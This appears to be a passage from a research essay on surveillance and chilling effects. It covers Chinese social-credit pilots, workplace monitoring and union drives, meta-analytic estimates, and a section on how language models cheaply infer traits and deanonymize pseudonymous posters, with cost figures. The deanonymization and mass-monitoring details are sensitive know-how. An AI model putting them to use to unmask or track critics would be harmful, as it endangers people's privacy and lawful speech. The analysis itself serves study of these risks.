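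Tirole describes the model as an exercise in social science fiction, and the Chinese schemes of 2018 did not meet several of its conditions. The model requires citizens to know how the rating works, but most residents of pilot cities didn't know that one existed. Commercial scores were also far more popular than the government's. Genevsky's third experiment supports one part of the model, since people marked down low scorers even after seeing them behave generously. But his participants had no reason to think that a low score might be a punishment for criticising the government. Students in Xu and colleagues' experiment liked the system less after learning that it punished critics, so some people might respect a neighbour blacklisted for criticism.

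### What would measure the effect on speech

Kostka's 18% figure comes closest to measuring the effect of scoring on political speech, but it is a single self-reported figure that doesn't distinguish political speech from ordinary politeness. No study in this literature appears to measure whether scoring reduced political posts, petitions or organizing.

The pilots offer a way to do it, because cities started them at different times. Researchers could compare the change in a city's protests or petitions after its pilot began with the change over the same months in cities that had not yet started one. The most informative comparison would use the cities that wrote in penalties for protesters and petitioners:

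**protests = β₁ × pilot + β₂ × (pilot × protest penalty) + city effect + month effect + error**

*Pilot* is 1 once a city's scheme is running, and *protest penalty* is 1 if its rules punish protesters or petitioners. β₁ is the change in cities that score people only for things such as debts and traffic offences. β₂ is the additional change in cities that punish protesters or petitioners, so it should be negative if the penalties deter protest. The CASM-China count of protests covers 2010 to mid-2017, which includes the start of the earliest pilots.

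Low awareness would make any effect hard to detect. Suppose 11% of residents know about their city's pilot, and knowing makes them 20% less likely to protest. If they would otherwise be as likely to protest as everyone else, protests would fall by only 0.11 × 20%, or 2.2%. With about ten cities that punish protest, random variation could easily hide a change that small. Surveying the same residents before and after a pilot starts would help, because researchers could compare those who know about the penalties with those who don't.

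Cities also choose whether to run a pilot. An ambitious mayor might introduce one in the same year that the police buy facial recognition, which Beraja and colleagues linked to less unrest, so researchers would need to control for those purchases. The central government's limits of December 2020 allow a second test. If some cities then dropped their penalties for petitioning, a recovery in petitions there, relative to cities that never had such penalties, would be good evidence that the penalties had deterred people. A lack of recovery would be harder to interpret, since residents may not have heard that the penalties were gone.

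## What does monitoring at work do to speech and union organizing?

Employees are more likely to know they are monitored than residents of China's pilot cities, most of whom didn't know that anyone was scoring them, because the scanner or tablet that monitors employees often shows them how fast to work. Their employer also knows their names and can dismiss them, so the effects of monitoring should be easier to see at work than in a city. Researchers have studied workplace monitoring since the 1980s but have mostly measured output and stress. Few have measured what workers say to each other or whether they join a union.

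### What an employer can record and infer

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists what firms' management software monitors, including whether people finish their tasks, how fast they work, where they are, how tired they seem, and the content or tone of their calls and emails. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, describes cameras in truck cabs that check whether drivers are watching the road, automated assistants that monitor call-centre conversations, and programs that log keystrokes.

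Employers can also use these records for inferential monitoring, such as estimating who is likely to quit. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) point out in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* that some software can identify which employees influence their colleagues. Union organizers look for the same people, but they have to do it through many one-to-one conversations.

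The best-documented attempt to predict union activity is Amazon's. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that internal documents leaked in 2020 describe a "heatmap" that ranked stores in Amazon's grocery chain, Whole Foods, by their risk of unionizing. It combined data such as staff turnover, calls to human resources and safety violations. Boguslaw (2025) describes another memo, which proposed a platform to analyse about 40 data sets, including the presence of local union branches.

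A store can rank high for union risk even if no one there mentions a union. A cashier's call to human resources about a broken freezer may raise her store's score, so workers can't hide their discontent by keeping quiet about unions. No one outside Amazon knows how well the rankings predicted union drives.

### How common is it?

Estimates of the share of US workers who are monitored at work range from about 40% to 90%, because the surveys asked different people about different things. In early 2025, the American Job Quality Survey interviewed 18,429 adults with recent paid work. Among employees, 42% reported that their employer used technology to monitor their performance at least a little, 40% reported none and 17% weren't sure. In *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, Hertel-Fernandez (2024) surveyed 1,273 US workers and found that 69%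 reported at least one kind of electronic monitoring, including 45% who reported cameras and 52% who reported device monitoring. Productivity monitoring, which is closest to what the larger survey asked about, was reported by 37%.

In an OECD survey of employers, 90% of US managers reported using software to monitor workers, more than in France, Germany, Italy, Japan or Spain. This is consistent with the workers' figures, since a manager can truthfully answer yes if the firm monitors one warehouse and none of its offices.

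Some groups report far more monitoring. In a European survey of people who work through online platforms, three quarters said their time was constantly tracked, two thirds said their communications were monitored and half said their screens were, according to Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*.

Workers' answers measure perceived monitoring, which can differ from what the employer has installed. *Digital Surveillance and Algorithmic Management in the Metal Industry* (Öngel, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 665 Turkish metalworkers in 109 unionized workplaces. People in the same factory, and even in the same job, disagreed about which systems monitored them. For example, some workers may not think of a turnstile as monitoring, while others see it as recording when they arrive. A third of respondents didn't know whether they had a performance score.

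### Stress, satisfaction and output

Two meta-analyses have combined the results of many studies of monitoring at work. Siegel and colleagues used 70 groups of participants from 63 studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) used 73 groups with 17,512 people in total. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

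| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues: groups | Correlation with monitoring | Ravid and colleagues, 2020: groups | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 21 | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | 11 | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 37 | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | not reported | not reported |

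*Brackets give the margin of error.*

A correlation of 0.11 is easier to picture as a comparison between two people. If half of all workers are monitored, the standard conversion is

**d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)**

where *r* is the correlation and *d* is the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. For stress, *d* is 0.22. If stress follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen monitored worker is more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one in about 56 of 100 such pairs. With no relationship it would be 50.

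Siegel and colleagues also estimate that the true correlation with stress varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the correlations follow a bell curve, monitored workers are less stressed than others in about a quarter of settings. The correlation was 0.27, or 65 of 100 pairs, when the system gave workers feedback on their performance, and indistinguishable from zero when it didn't. A worker who sees her score drop all day probably feels monitored in a way that a colleague whose activity is silently logged doesn't.

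The two teams agree that monitoring is associated with more stress, but they seem to disagree about performance. In the 2020 analysis, monitored people did somewhat better on their main tasks (0.11). The gain was largest when the monitoring was for safety or record-keeping (0.20), smaller when it was for appraising people (0.08), and absent when nobody gave a reason for it (−0.05). Siegel and colleagues left out studies of hand-washing in hospitals, where monitoring targets one simple behaviour, and this may explain some of the difference. The 2022 version by Ravid and colleagues pooled more data and reported no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

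Many of the pooled studies are a poor guide to monitoring in a 2026 warehouse. Half of those in Siegel and colleagues' analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and in one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. The correlation between monitoring and stress was zero in laboratories and 0.16 in workplaces. Laboratory studies may miss the stress because participants can't lose their jobs. But most of the workplace studies are not randomised, so part of that correlation may arise because employers monitor stressful jobs more closely.

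### Breaking more rules

Monitored workers reported slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as browsing the web on work time, even though employers often use monitoring to prevent misconduct. The correlation of 0.09 comes almost entirely from workplace data, so the explanation could be that employers monitor people who misbehave.

An experiment by the management scholar Chase Thiel and colleagues, whose study Siegel and colleagues included, makes that explanation less likely to be complete. People who believed they were under electronic surveillance cheated more often on a task than people who didn't. The researchers attribute this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their conduct, because somebody else is in charge of catching them. That would also fit White and Zimbardo's finding that surveillance produced both restraint and disrespect.

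Some workers break rules simply because they are under pressure to work fast. In Öngel's survey, a third of the metalworkers said such pressure sometimes made them break safety rules. A worker who skips a safety step to meet a target complies with the monitoring but breaks a rule that it doesn't cover.

### The vote at Bessemer

In early 2021, workers at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, voted on whether to join the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union. For *Weaponizing the Workplace*, Wiggin (2025) interviewed 42 Amazon workers and obtained court documents about the campaign through a freedom-of-information request. He found that Amazon used its everyday worker-management systems to oppose the union, and that these systems made it easier to intimidate workers, persuade them, and win them back.

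| What Amazon did | How it could cost the union votes | Chilling effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned workers at compulsory anti-union meetings, which brought up their efficiency and disciplinary records | Workers fear that open support will be held against them | Yes |
| Monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them nominally private | Workers who know about it stop posting, and managers can find organizers | Yes, or preemption if managers remove the organizers |
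| Sent anti-union messages through the app that workers need for shifts and pay | Workers hear one side much more often | No |
| Relaxed quotas and brought in more human-resources staff | Workers have fewer complaints | No |

Wiggin calls easing quotas before a union vote "algorithmic slack-cutting". An employer who sets quotas by software can loosen them within days and tighten them again after the vote. This resembles a Chinese grid worker heading off a protest by getting the heating fixed, except that the employer had set the quotas workers were complaining about.

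The Facebook groups show how monitoring can prompt speech that the employer then monitors. According to Boguslaw's account of Wiggin's study, workers joined partly because of stress from the warehouse's systems, and used the groups to share complaints and ways around the rules. The company's programme then looked for posts about complaints, strikes and protests, and some workers told Wiggin they had lost their jobs over posts about working conditions.

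The workers voted against the union by 1,798 to 738. That result alone can't prove the surveillance system "highly effective", as Boguslaw writes it did, because nobody knows how the vote would have gone without it. For monitoring alone to have decided the election, it would have had to turn at least 531 supporters into opponents, about a fifth of the 2,536 people in the count, or keep more than 1,060 supporters from voting. Karpa's warning in Kazakhstan silenced 3.3 people in 100, which in Bessemer would be about 84 voters. Amazon's campaign was much longer and more intense than a sentence in a survey, but the comparison suggests that monitoring could explain such a wide margin only in combination with the company's other tactics.

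The ballots were also secret, so an employee could oppose the union in front of her manager and vote for it by post. Fear is more likely to have affected earlier steps, such as signing a card, wearing a badge or talking to a colleague in the canteen. These steps determine how many people hear the case for a union from somebody they trust.

US labour officials ordered a second vote, partly because Amazon had persuaded the postal service to put a mailbox outside the warehouse, which could make workers think the company controlled the ballot. Workers rejected the union again in 2022. That same spring, workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island voted to unionize, although the company has yet to agree a contract with them. Amazon presumably uses similar tools to manage workers at both warehouses, so monitoring did not determine the result.

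### Other campaigns

Reiber and colleagues reviewed 142 documents about union drives at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They found that monitoring often helped employers without frightening workers. Employers used scheduling software to move union supporters to other stores, and Boston University's online teaching system contained much of the striking teachers' course data, which made the strikers easier to replace. At Amazon, cameras and tracking software kept people apart on the warehouse floor. Some worked whole shifts at one station without talking to a colleague, so even those who weren't afraid had little chance to discuss a union.

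The documents are good evidence that these things happened, because several come from legal proceedings or company leaks. They are weaker evidence about employers' motives. Reiber and colleagues deliberately left out employers' statements, and Reiber helped organize the union at Boston University. The researchers also chose campaigns in which the press had already reported a large role for technology, so the cases can't show how often technology matters.

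The closest thing to a national figure comes from surveys of union organizers cited by Hertel-Fernandez. Employers used electronic tools to discourage organizing in 14% of private-sector union elections in 1999–2003 and 32% in 2016–2021. These figures don't measure how many votes the tools changed. Comparing the results of elections with and without the tools would mislead, because employers who expect to win have less reason to spend money on them. As with police cameras, monitoring may be heaviest where support for organizing is strongest.

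No published study appears to estimate the causal effect of electronic monitoring on union votes, petitions or signed cards. The interviews show several ways monitoring could reduce them, and the leaked documents show that at least one large employer tried to use it for this purpose.

### Drivers and couriers

The app that monitors drivers and couriers also manages them. It assigns their work, records every trip and can cut them off. US platforms usually classify these workers as independent contractors, so they lack the bargaining rights that warehouse employees have. In the expected-cost formula, a courier's chance of being identified is close to 100% while she is logged in. The punishment can be as simple as fewer orders, and she may be unable to prove that she was punished.

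Couriers and drivers also have no canteen where they can meet. Reiber and colleagues mention research showing how WhatsApp helps unions bring together workers who never share a workplace. Phone groups therefore matter more to these workers than to a warehouse crew, and the Facebook monitoring at Amazon suggests that an employer could monitor them. Reiber and colleagues also report that Amazon used its delivery app, Amazon Flex, to replace striking workers, probably without the replacements knowing about the strike. This weakens a strike without monitoring or frightening the strikers.

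### When monitoring becomes the complaint

People sometimes organize because of monitoring. Öngel divided the Turkish metalworkers into three groups by how much pressure they felt from digital systems, and compared what each group wanted from their union.

| | Least pressure (48% of workers) | Most pressure (23% of workers) |
|---|---|---|
| No view on what the union should do | 35% | 10% |
| Union should get the pace of work reduced | 17% | 35% |
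| Union should stop employers using data as grounds for dismissal | 41% | 58% |
| Union should find out and explain what data employers collect | 61% | 69% |

The pattern is the opposite of a chilling effect, at least for demands that workers make through their union. But these workers already had a union, and it commissioned the survey, so they could safely tell it what they wanted. In a workplace without a union, the first person to complain has no one to protect her. The survey was also taken at only one point in time, and Öngel acknowledges that some workers may be more critical of everything, which would make them report more pressure and want more from the union.

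The number of systems that workers noticed was almost unrelated to how much pressure they felt. Cameras and tablets that gave workers individual orders were both associated with more pressure, while turnstiles and time clocks were not. Öngel concludes that people mind monitoring when it is tied to them personally. The data only partly support this. Performance scores are as personal as anything on the list, but workers who had them felt only slightly more pressure than others, and the difference could be due to chance.

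In the survey, pressure was most strongly related to workers' knowledge of the systems. Workers who said they knew exactly how the systems reached decisions averaged 3.23 on the five-point pressure scale, compared with 2.04 for those who knew least. Perhaps workers who understand a system see how much it controls, or perhaps people under pressure make more effort to understand it. If the first explanation is right, telling workers how a system monitors them could increase both their fear of it and their desire to do something about it.

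American data are consistent with the idea that monitoring leads some workers to organize, but don't confirm it. Hertel-Fernandez found that union members were 33% more likely than other workers to report regular automated monitoring. Monitoring may also be more common in industries where unions are strong, or members may notice it more because their contracts require employers to disclose it. In his 2025 survey of 1,634 union members, 38% said their contract had at least one rule on automated monitoring or management, and close to half didn't know enough about their contract to say.

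### What the law forbids

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects the right of most private-sector employees in the United States to organize. It bars employers from spying on union activity or creating the impression that they are doing so. A supervisor who tells an employee after a union meeting, "I hear you had a good turnout last night," may have broken the law even if he was guessing, because she could reasonably conclude that someone was watching the meeting.

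The impression rule makes labour law unusual in treating perceived monitoring as a harm. An employee who feels chilled by her supervisor's remark has grounds for a complaint whether or not anyone was watching. The people who sued over government surveillance in *Clapper* did not have grounds to sue based on a similar feeling.

The rule works less well for software. According to Mignucci (2025), in *Extraordinary Times, Extraordinary Measures*, the law does not treat routine electronic monitoring as an unfair labour practice because it is not "out of the ordinary". A manager who starts reading emails for hints of a union campaign breaks the law, but a system that has always scanned every email may be legal. Mignucci argues that constant monitoring chills organizing at least as much as monitoring that starts when a campaign begins. This is plausible, but there are no measurements comparing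 the two.

In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the act, wrote a memo urging the board to change this. She wanted it to presume that an employer breaks the law if its monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from organizing. The memo did not bind the board, and William Cowen, the acting general counsel under President Trump, withdrew it in February 2025. In July 2026, *Who's Got the Power*, by EPIC and the National Institute for Workers' Rights, still called on the board to presume that the more intrusive kinds of electronic surveillance are illegal and to require employers to disclose all electronic surveillance.

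The European Union has gone further for platform workers. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive bars digital labour platforms from processing personal data to predict whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union or bargaining collectively. A delivery app, for example, could not use its couriers' data to build something like the Whole Foods heatmap. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is no evidence yet of its effects. The directive doesn't cover ordinary employers, although EU data protection law gives extra protection to information about union membership.

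### Why output is a poor guide to speech

The workplace meta-analyses cover far more people than the experiments on speech, but they are not a reliable guide to how surveillance affects politics. Their correlation of almost zero between monitoring and performance does not show that people soon ignore a monitor. Employers want output and reward it, whereas a watcher that chills speech does so by threatening punishment. A worker could therefore respond to a camera by packing more boxes and talking less.

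Output can also stay the same while conversation falls. Suppose a warehouse worker packs two boxes a minute for 50 minutes of each hour and talks to colleagues for the other ten. When her employer starts recording every pause, she cuts the talking to four minutes, but stress slows her to 1.8 boxes a minute, so she packs about 101 boxes an hour instead of 100. A study of output would find no effect of monitoring, although she now has 60% less time to hear about a union.

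Stress and job satisfaction are also poor substitutes for measuring fear, though they may seem closer to it. A worker exhausted by quotas can still speak her mind, and the workers under the most pressure in Öngel's study had the most definite demands. Workers may also feel calm because they learned long ago which subjects to avoid.

The consequences of being monitored by an employer and by the state also differ. Employees can lose their income over a remark, but they may be able to find another job or rely on a union contract. A citizen who fears the state can't easily move to another country, though in a democracy she may have much less to fear from the state than from her boss. The workplace research is most useful for understanding political expression where work and politics overlap, as when an employer reads what its staff post in their own time. Workers who avoid politics online because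 of their employer are part of the chilling effect, even if no government is watching them.

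## How large an effect should we expect as AI does the watching?

Estimates of how monitoring affects expression range from no detectable change to silencing nearly half of a population. The table lists the main estimates but excludes workplace studies, which mostly measured output and stress.

| Study | Setting | Outcome | Absolute change | Relative change | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
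| Karpa | Kazakhstan, warning in a survey | Political questions answered | −3.3 points, from 69.4% | −5% | Strong (randomised) |
| Festic and colleagues | Switzerland, news about dataveillance | Searching for sensitive information | −3.5 points* | −7%* | Strong (randomised, repeated) |
| Festic and colleagues | Same | Disclosing personal information | −6.5 points* | −13%* | Strong (randomised, repeated) |
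| Xu | China, server that names complainants | Willingness to complain (1–4) | −0.28 steps | No starting share | Strong, but about an imagined case |
| Stubenvoll and Binder | Austria, lessons on online privacy | Web browsing | None detected | None detected | Randomised, but small |
| *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* | Eleven countries, Snowden leaks | Sensitive Google searches | −2.1 index points | −5% to −16% | Medium (comparison terms) |
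| Beraja and colleagues | China, police facial recognition | All local unrest | −0.04 to −0.15 events a quarter | −1.5% to −6% | Medium (includes preemption) |
| Penney | English Wikipedia, Snowden leaks | Views of 48 articles | −527,000 to −995,000 a month | −19% to −34% | Weak to medium (other causes likely) |
| Büchi and colleagues | Switzerland, survey | Do not always share opinions | 45% say so | Not a change | Weak (self-report) |
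| PEN America | US writers, survey | Avoided a topic | 16% say so | Not a change | Weak (self-report, few replies) |

*\*If half of people would otherwise do it.*

Karpa's 5% is the 3.3-point drop divided by the 69.4% of questions that people answered without a warning. The same drop is an 11% rise in refusals, because people refused only 30.6% of questions without a warning.

The 5% fall matches the figure Tucker gave for sensitive American searches in 2014, but other versions of that estimate are two or three times larger. StatsChat also noted a similar fall in other categories of search, which makes it harder to attribute the whole drop to fear of the government.

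### Why an average would mislead

The Swiss 45% is the share of people who ever hold back, while Karpa's 5% is the share of answers lost on one occasion. If each of those Swiss users withholds one comment in ten, and everyone comments equally often, 4.5% of comments disappear, close to Karpa's figure. So a majority of Swiss internet users can report holding back at least occasionally, as Daoust-Braun notes, while Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2025) call the effects found so far "often small" in *How need- and norm-based motives for digital communication mitigate the chilling effects*.

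The studies also differ in how much people heard about monitoring. Karpa's participants read one message, while Wikipedia's readers had weeks of front-page news.

Stronger designs have mostly produced smaller estimates, partly because weaker designs don't separate the effect of monitoring from other causes, such as fading interest in the Boston bombing. But randomised experiments measure only the effect of one more reminder of monitoring, and they can miss people who leave. In Japan, Eck and colleagues found that people were substantially more likely to quit a survey after a reminder of government monitoring, and a count of refusals would not include those who quit.

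Odds ratios are a better way to apply a result from one kind of act to another. The Kazakh and Swiss experiments gave odds ratios of 0.86, 0.87 and 0.77. For something that 70% of people do, these ratios imply a drop of 3 to 6 percentage points, or 4% to 8% of the people who do it. For something that only 2% do, such as joining a march, the drop is at most half a point, but that is 13% to 23% of participants. Nobody has tested whether the odds ratio for answering a survey also holds for marching.

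### Noticing and identifying people become cheap

AI mainly affects two factors in the expected-cost formula, the chance of being noticed and the chance of being identified.

Automated monitoring used to be crude. The Homeland Security keyword list included "agriculture" and "pirates", so it could flag a farmer's post and miss a complaint about the president. An agency can now use a language model to check whether a post criticises the government, whatever words it uses.

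Suppose a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens (word fragments) and each post takes 100 tokens, including the instructions. Reading a million posts then costs $10. A person who spent ten seconds on each post would need about 2,800 hours, which would cost about $56,000 at $20 an hour. These prices are assumptions, but the model would still be far cheaper at a hundred times the price.

Models can also infer personal details that people never state. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that fairly simple models can infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments. *Position* (2025) reports that language models can infer location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation, and *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that they can infer age, income and sex from text. A foreign student who never mentions her nationality may still reveal it through the exams and holidays she writes about.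 Only 5.8% of the published work surveyed in *Position* studies this kind of inference.

The best evidence on identification comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and had an AI agent search the web for the person. The agent identified 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for nearly all the others. Each search cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

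Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that those users had published their own identities, which made them easier to find than people who try to hide. The agent found 25% to 52% of the users in two smaller Reddit sets. A more realistic test used partly redacted interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent named nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

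Lermen and colleagues argue that an attacker should find fewer ordinary users but make no more wrong guesses about them. Even so, a larger share of the names it gives could be wrong. The agent named the wrong person for 7.4% of the Hacker News users. If it did the same for careful users but correctly named only 10% of them, about four in ten of the names it gave would be wrong. Someone who never posted anything could then have reason to fear punishment for a stranger's post.

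An attacker can reduce these errors by guessing only when the evidence is strong. Lermen and colleagues built a second system that extracts clues from posts, searches a database for similar profiles, compares the closest ones and rates its confidence in each match. When they required 99% of its guesses to be right, it linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. On a harder task, matching one person's comments in different Reddit film communities, it found only 2.8% of the matches. Models have improved since those tests, so the figures are more likely to be too low than too high for the same tasks today.

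At 4 dollars each, searching for the people behind 100,000 anonymous accounts would cost 400,000 dollars. Marthews and Tucker describe earlier surveillance that took far more effort and kept dossiers on little more than a third of the population.

Governments and employers already use AI to monitor people. Karpa cites a 2019 count of more than 75 countries with surveillance tools associated with AI. More recent cases include the face-scanning app used by American immigration agents and Amazon's ranking of stores by union risk. There is much more public evidence that language models can read what critics write or identify anonymous ones than that governments and employers use them to do so.

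### Punishment depends on law and politics

Suppose the visa holder from the earlier example posts under a pseudonym and puts her chance of being noticed at 1% and her chance of being identified at only 5%. Her expected cost is then 1 dollar, well below the 20 dollars a post is worth to her. If she learns that software reads every post and often finds the author, she might raise those estimates to 50% and 40%. Her expected cost would then be 400 dollars, and she would stop posting.

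The chance of punishment stayed at 2%. That chance depends on whether her post is legal, whether courts would protect her and whether officials want to pursue critics.

A shortage of staff to handle the extra cases would protect her only from punishments that need staff, such as prosecution. Cancelling someone's trusted-traveller status or sending a courier fewer orders takes little work, and software could do either automatically. Penalties that take little work may therefore matter more under AI monitoring than severe ones, because officials can apply them to nearly everyone they identify.

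AI monitoring should change behavior less where people already assume that officials see everything, and most among people who rely on pseudonyms and believe that nobody would take the trouble to identify them.

### Three scenarios

The table below gives ranges for the fall in lawful political expression a year after AI monitoring begins, compared with the same population without it. These ranges are judgments based on stated assumptions, not statistical margins of error.

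| Scenario | People who know | Fall in common acts among those who know | Overall fall, common acts | Overall fall, rare acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring hidden | 0–10% | 3–10% | 0–1% | 0–3% |
| Monitoring known, rarely punished | 30–80% | 3–10% | 1–8% | 3–20% |
| Monitoring known and punished | 70–95% | 15–40% | 10–40% | 25–65% |

A common act is one that 70% of people would otherwise do, such as answering a political question, and a rare act is one that 2% would otherwise do. The overall fall is the share of people who know about the monitoring multiplied by the fall among them. At the top of the middle row, for example, 80% of people know and do the act 10% less, so the overall fall is 8%. The figures for rare acts assume the same odds ratio as for common ones.

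Almost nobody knows about hidden monitoring, so almost nobody changes their behaviour in response. Officials can still use what they learn to stop organizers, so the number of protests could fall without a chilling effect. A leak would quickly move the country into the second scenario.

The 3–10% range in the first two rows comes from the experiments and the search data. The low end is what would remain of an effect like Karpa's if part of it wore off within the year, and the high end is near the middle of the Google estimates.

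The third scenario has the weakest evidence, because no experimenter can randomly punish people for lawful speech. Two results suggest a much larger effect. Students in Xu's study expected the share of their hall who would complain to fall by 16 points, from an average of 44%, when the university could identify complainants. In Penney's survey, 40% said a personal legal threat would make them much less likely to speak about certain topics, compared with 22% for government monitoring alone. Both results are predictions about imagined situations, so the range of 15–40% is little more than an informed guess.

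The averages also hide differences between groups. In the third scenario, a visa holder might stop posting altogether while a citizen with a secure job posts as before. If the state punishes only visa holders, the overall fall in posting could be small even though a group with much to say has stopped.

### How one nervous person can stop a march

Small effects on individuals can produce a large effect on a group when people wait for others to act first. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described this with a threshold model, in which each person joins a crowd once enough others have joined.

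Suppose 100 people are in a square, each with a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for joining a march. The person with threshold 0 starts marching alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one marcher and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are marching.

Now suppose news of facial recognition makes only the person with threshold 1 slightly more cautious, so that they need to see two marchers before joining. The first person starts, nobody is willing to be second, and the march has one participant instead of 100. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, a change too small for any survey to detect.

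The size of the loss depends on who becomes more cautious. The march stops at 50 people if the person with threshold 50 moves to 51, and at 98 if the person with threshold 98 moves to 99. If the person is picked at random, the march loses about half its participants on average. If three people in the hundred, roughly the share that Karpa's warning silenced, each become one step more cautious, the average turnout is 24.

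This example is fragile by design, because exactly one person stands at each threshold. If there were 200 people, two at each threshold, one of them could become more cautious and all 200 would still march. Real crowds probably have some of this slack, and people also join with friends or because they care about the cause. The model therefore shows that a small chill can stop a protest, but not how often that happens.

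The people with the lowest thresholds matter most, and they are the organizers surveillance is most likely to reach. Detaining the person with threshold 0 stops the march, just as frightening her does.

### What people think others will think of them

People's expectations of each other also affect written criticism, as Fisman, Li and Miao found in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (2025). In September 2023, China invited comments on a draft law that would have punished vaguely defined acts "harming national sentiments". The researchers showed some of 2,122 people one-minute clips from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that supported or criticised the law. They then invited everyone to write a comment, which the researchers would submit anonymously to the government.

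Among people who saw no clip, 11.4% wrote a comment opposing the law. A nationalist clip lowered this by 4.8 points, or 42%, and a critical clip raised it by 6.6 points. Seeing one of each made no difference. The nationalist clip's odds ratio is 0.55, a much larger effect than the 0.86 for Karpa's warning, but the clips had nothing to do with monitoring.

Fisman and colleagues think the clips worked largely through people's beliefs about what others thought. Asked how unpatriotic critics of the law were, participants gave an average rating of 5.1 out of 10 but guessed that others would average 5.6. In the main experiment, the emotional nationalist clip silenced more critics than the calm one. In a follow-up, 536 people watched one of the two clips and then learned the true average, and the emotional clip no longer silenced more critics.

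The follow-up is weaker evidence than it looks because everyone in it saw a nationalist clip, so it can't show whether the clips still silenced people compared with no clip. Its estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a large remaining difference between the two clips, and the change from the main experiment is not statistically significant for opposing comments.

The researchers also doubt that fear of the government played much of a role. In their list experiment with 312 people, about one in ten seemed to believe that the government would punish critics, a result that could be due to chance. But the experiment could rule out only a share above 20%. Since about one person in nine criticised the law in the first place, a fear shared by one in five could still matter a good deal.

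The experiment suggests that people under monitoring may fall silent because they expect disapproval, even if they expect no punishment. News that the state watches critics could have the same effect if readers conclude that critics are rare or disreputable. The follow-up also hints that telling people how many others share or tolerate their view might counter this effect, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

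### Habituation, encryption and backlash

People get used to being watched, although the scenarios assume that some of the effect lasts for a year. Penney noted, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, that the fall in Google searches lasted only a few months, but Marthews and Tucker found that it persisted through 2013. The effect of the Chinese clips had disappeared after six to twelve months, when about nine in ten respondents no longer clearly recalled the provision. Habit also makes lasting change less likely. In a survey of Dutch and American users that Festic and colleagues cite, younger people were unwilling to change their media use because they depended on their phones.

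Habituation helps less when people often get new reasons to worry. Suppose each scandal cuts political posting by 5% and half of the remaining effect wears off every three months. With one scandal a year, the loss falls to 0.3% before the next one. With one every three months, the loss eventually moves between 10% just after each scandal and 5% just before the next. If cheap monitoring produces more arrests, leaks and lawsuits, the effect of each will have less time to wear off.

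Encryption lowers the chance of being noticed by keeping outsiders from reading private messages, but it doesn't protect public posts under a pseudonym, which are what Lermen and colleagues' agent used. Anonymity seems to help people speak. Karpa cites research on civic dialogue platforms that found participants were more willing to express themselves when their voices were disguised. But in his own experiment, a promise of encryption had no effect, perhaps because people did not believe it. A disguised voice also offers less protection if software can identify speakers from what they say.

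Users can also try to remove the clues. *Beyond PII* describes browser extensions that highlight personal details so people can delete or blur them before sending a message. The extensions will probably catch an address more easily than a combination of clues, since the agent in the Hacker News test found two thirds of its targets after the researchers had removed all directly identifying details. To stay anonymous, a user might also have to leave out her job, her town and her hobbies, which would itself be a chilling effect on ordinary conversation.

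Backlash is the hardest of the three to predict. Festic and colleagues found only rare cases of people who became more comfortable communicating online after reading about dataveillance, but in Hong Kong, residents who were more frightened engaged more on social media. An average effect is the number of people who fall silent minus the number who speak up. If five people in 100 stop posting and two start, a study reports a fall of three, although seven changed their behaviour.

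The two who start may matter more than you would expect from only two people. In the stalled march of 100 people, nobody had a threshold of 1 and two people had a threshold of 2. If the cameras make one of those two angry enough to follow a single marcher, all 100 march again. Punishing a well-known critic could stop a march or start one, depending on whether it frightens or angers the few people willing to go first.

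## How could a growing chill be tracked?

In September 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency that reviews government surveillance, published a report on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 allowed intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their messages to and from Americans. According to *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* (Eddington, 2026), the board recorded that the government said it had not assessed whether this collection chilled speech because it had "no reliable way to do so".

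Eddington doesn't name the agency that gave this answer. He takes it as an admission that the government never tried to measure the effect. But the question was only about Section 702, and hardly anyone could tell whether they had held back because of that programme or because of surveillance in general, so the government was probably right on that narrow point. The total effect of surveillance is easier to measure, though only roughly.

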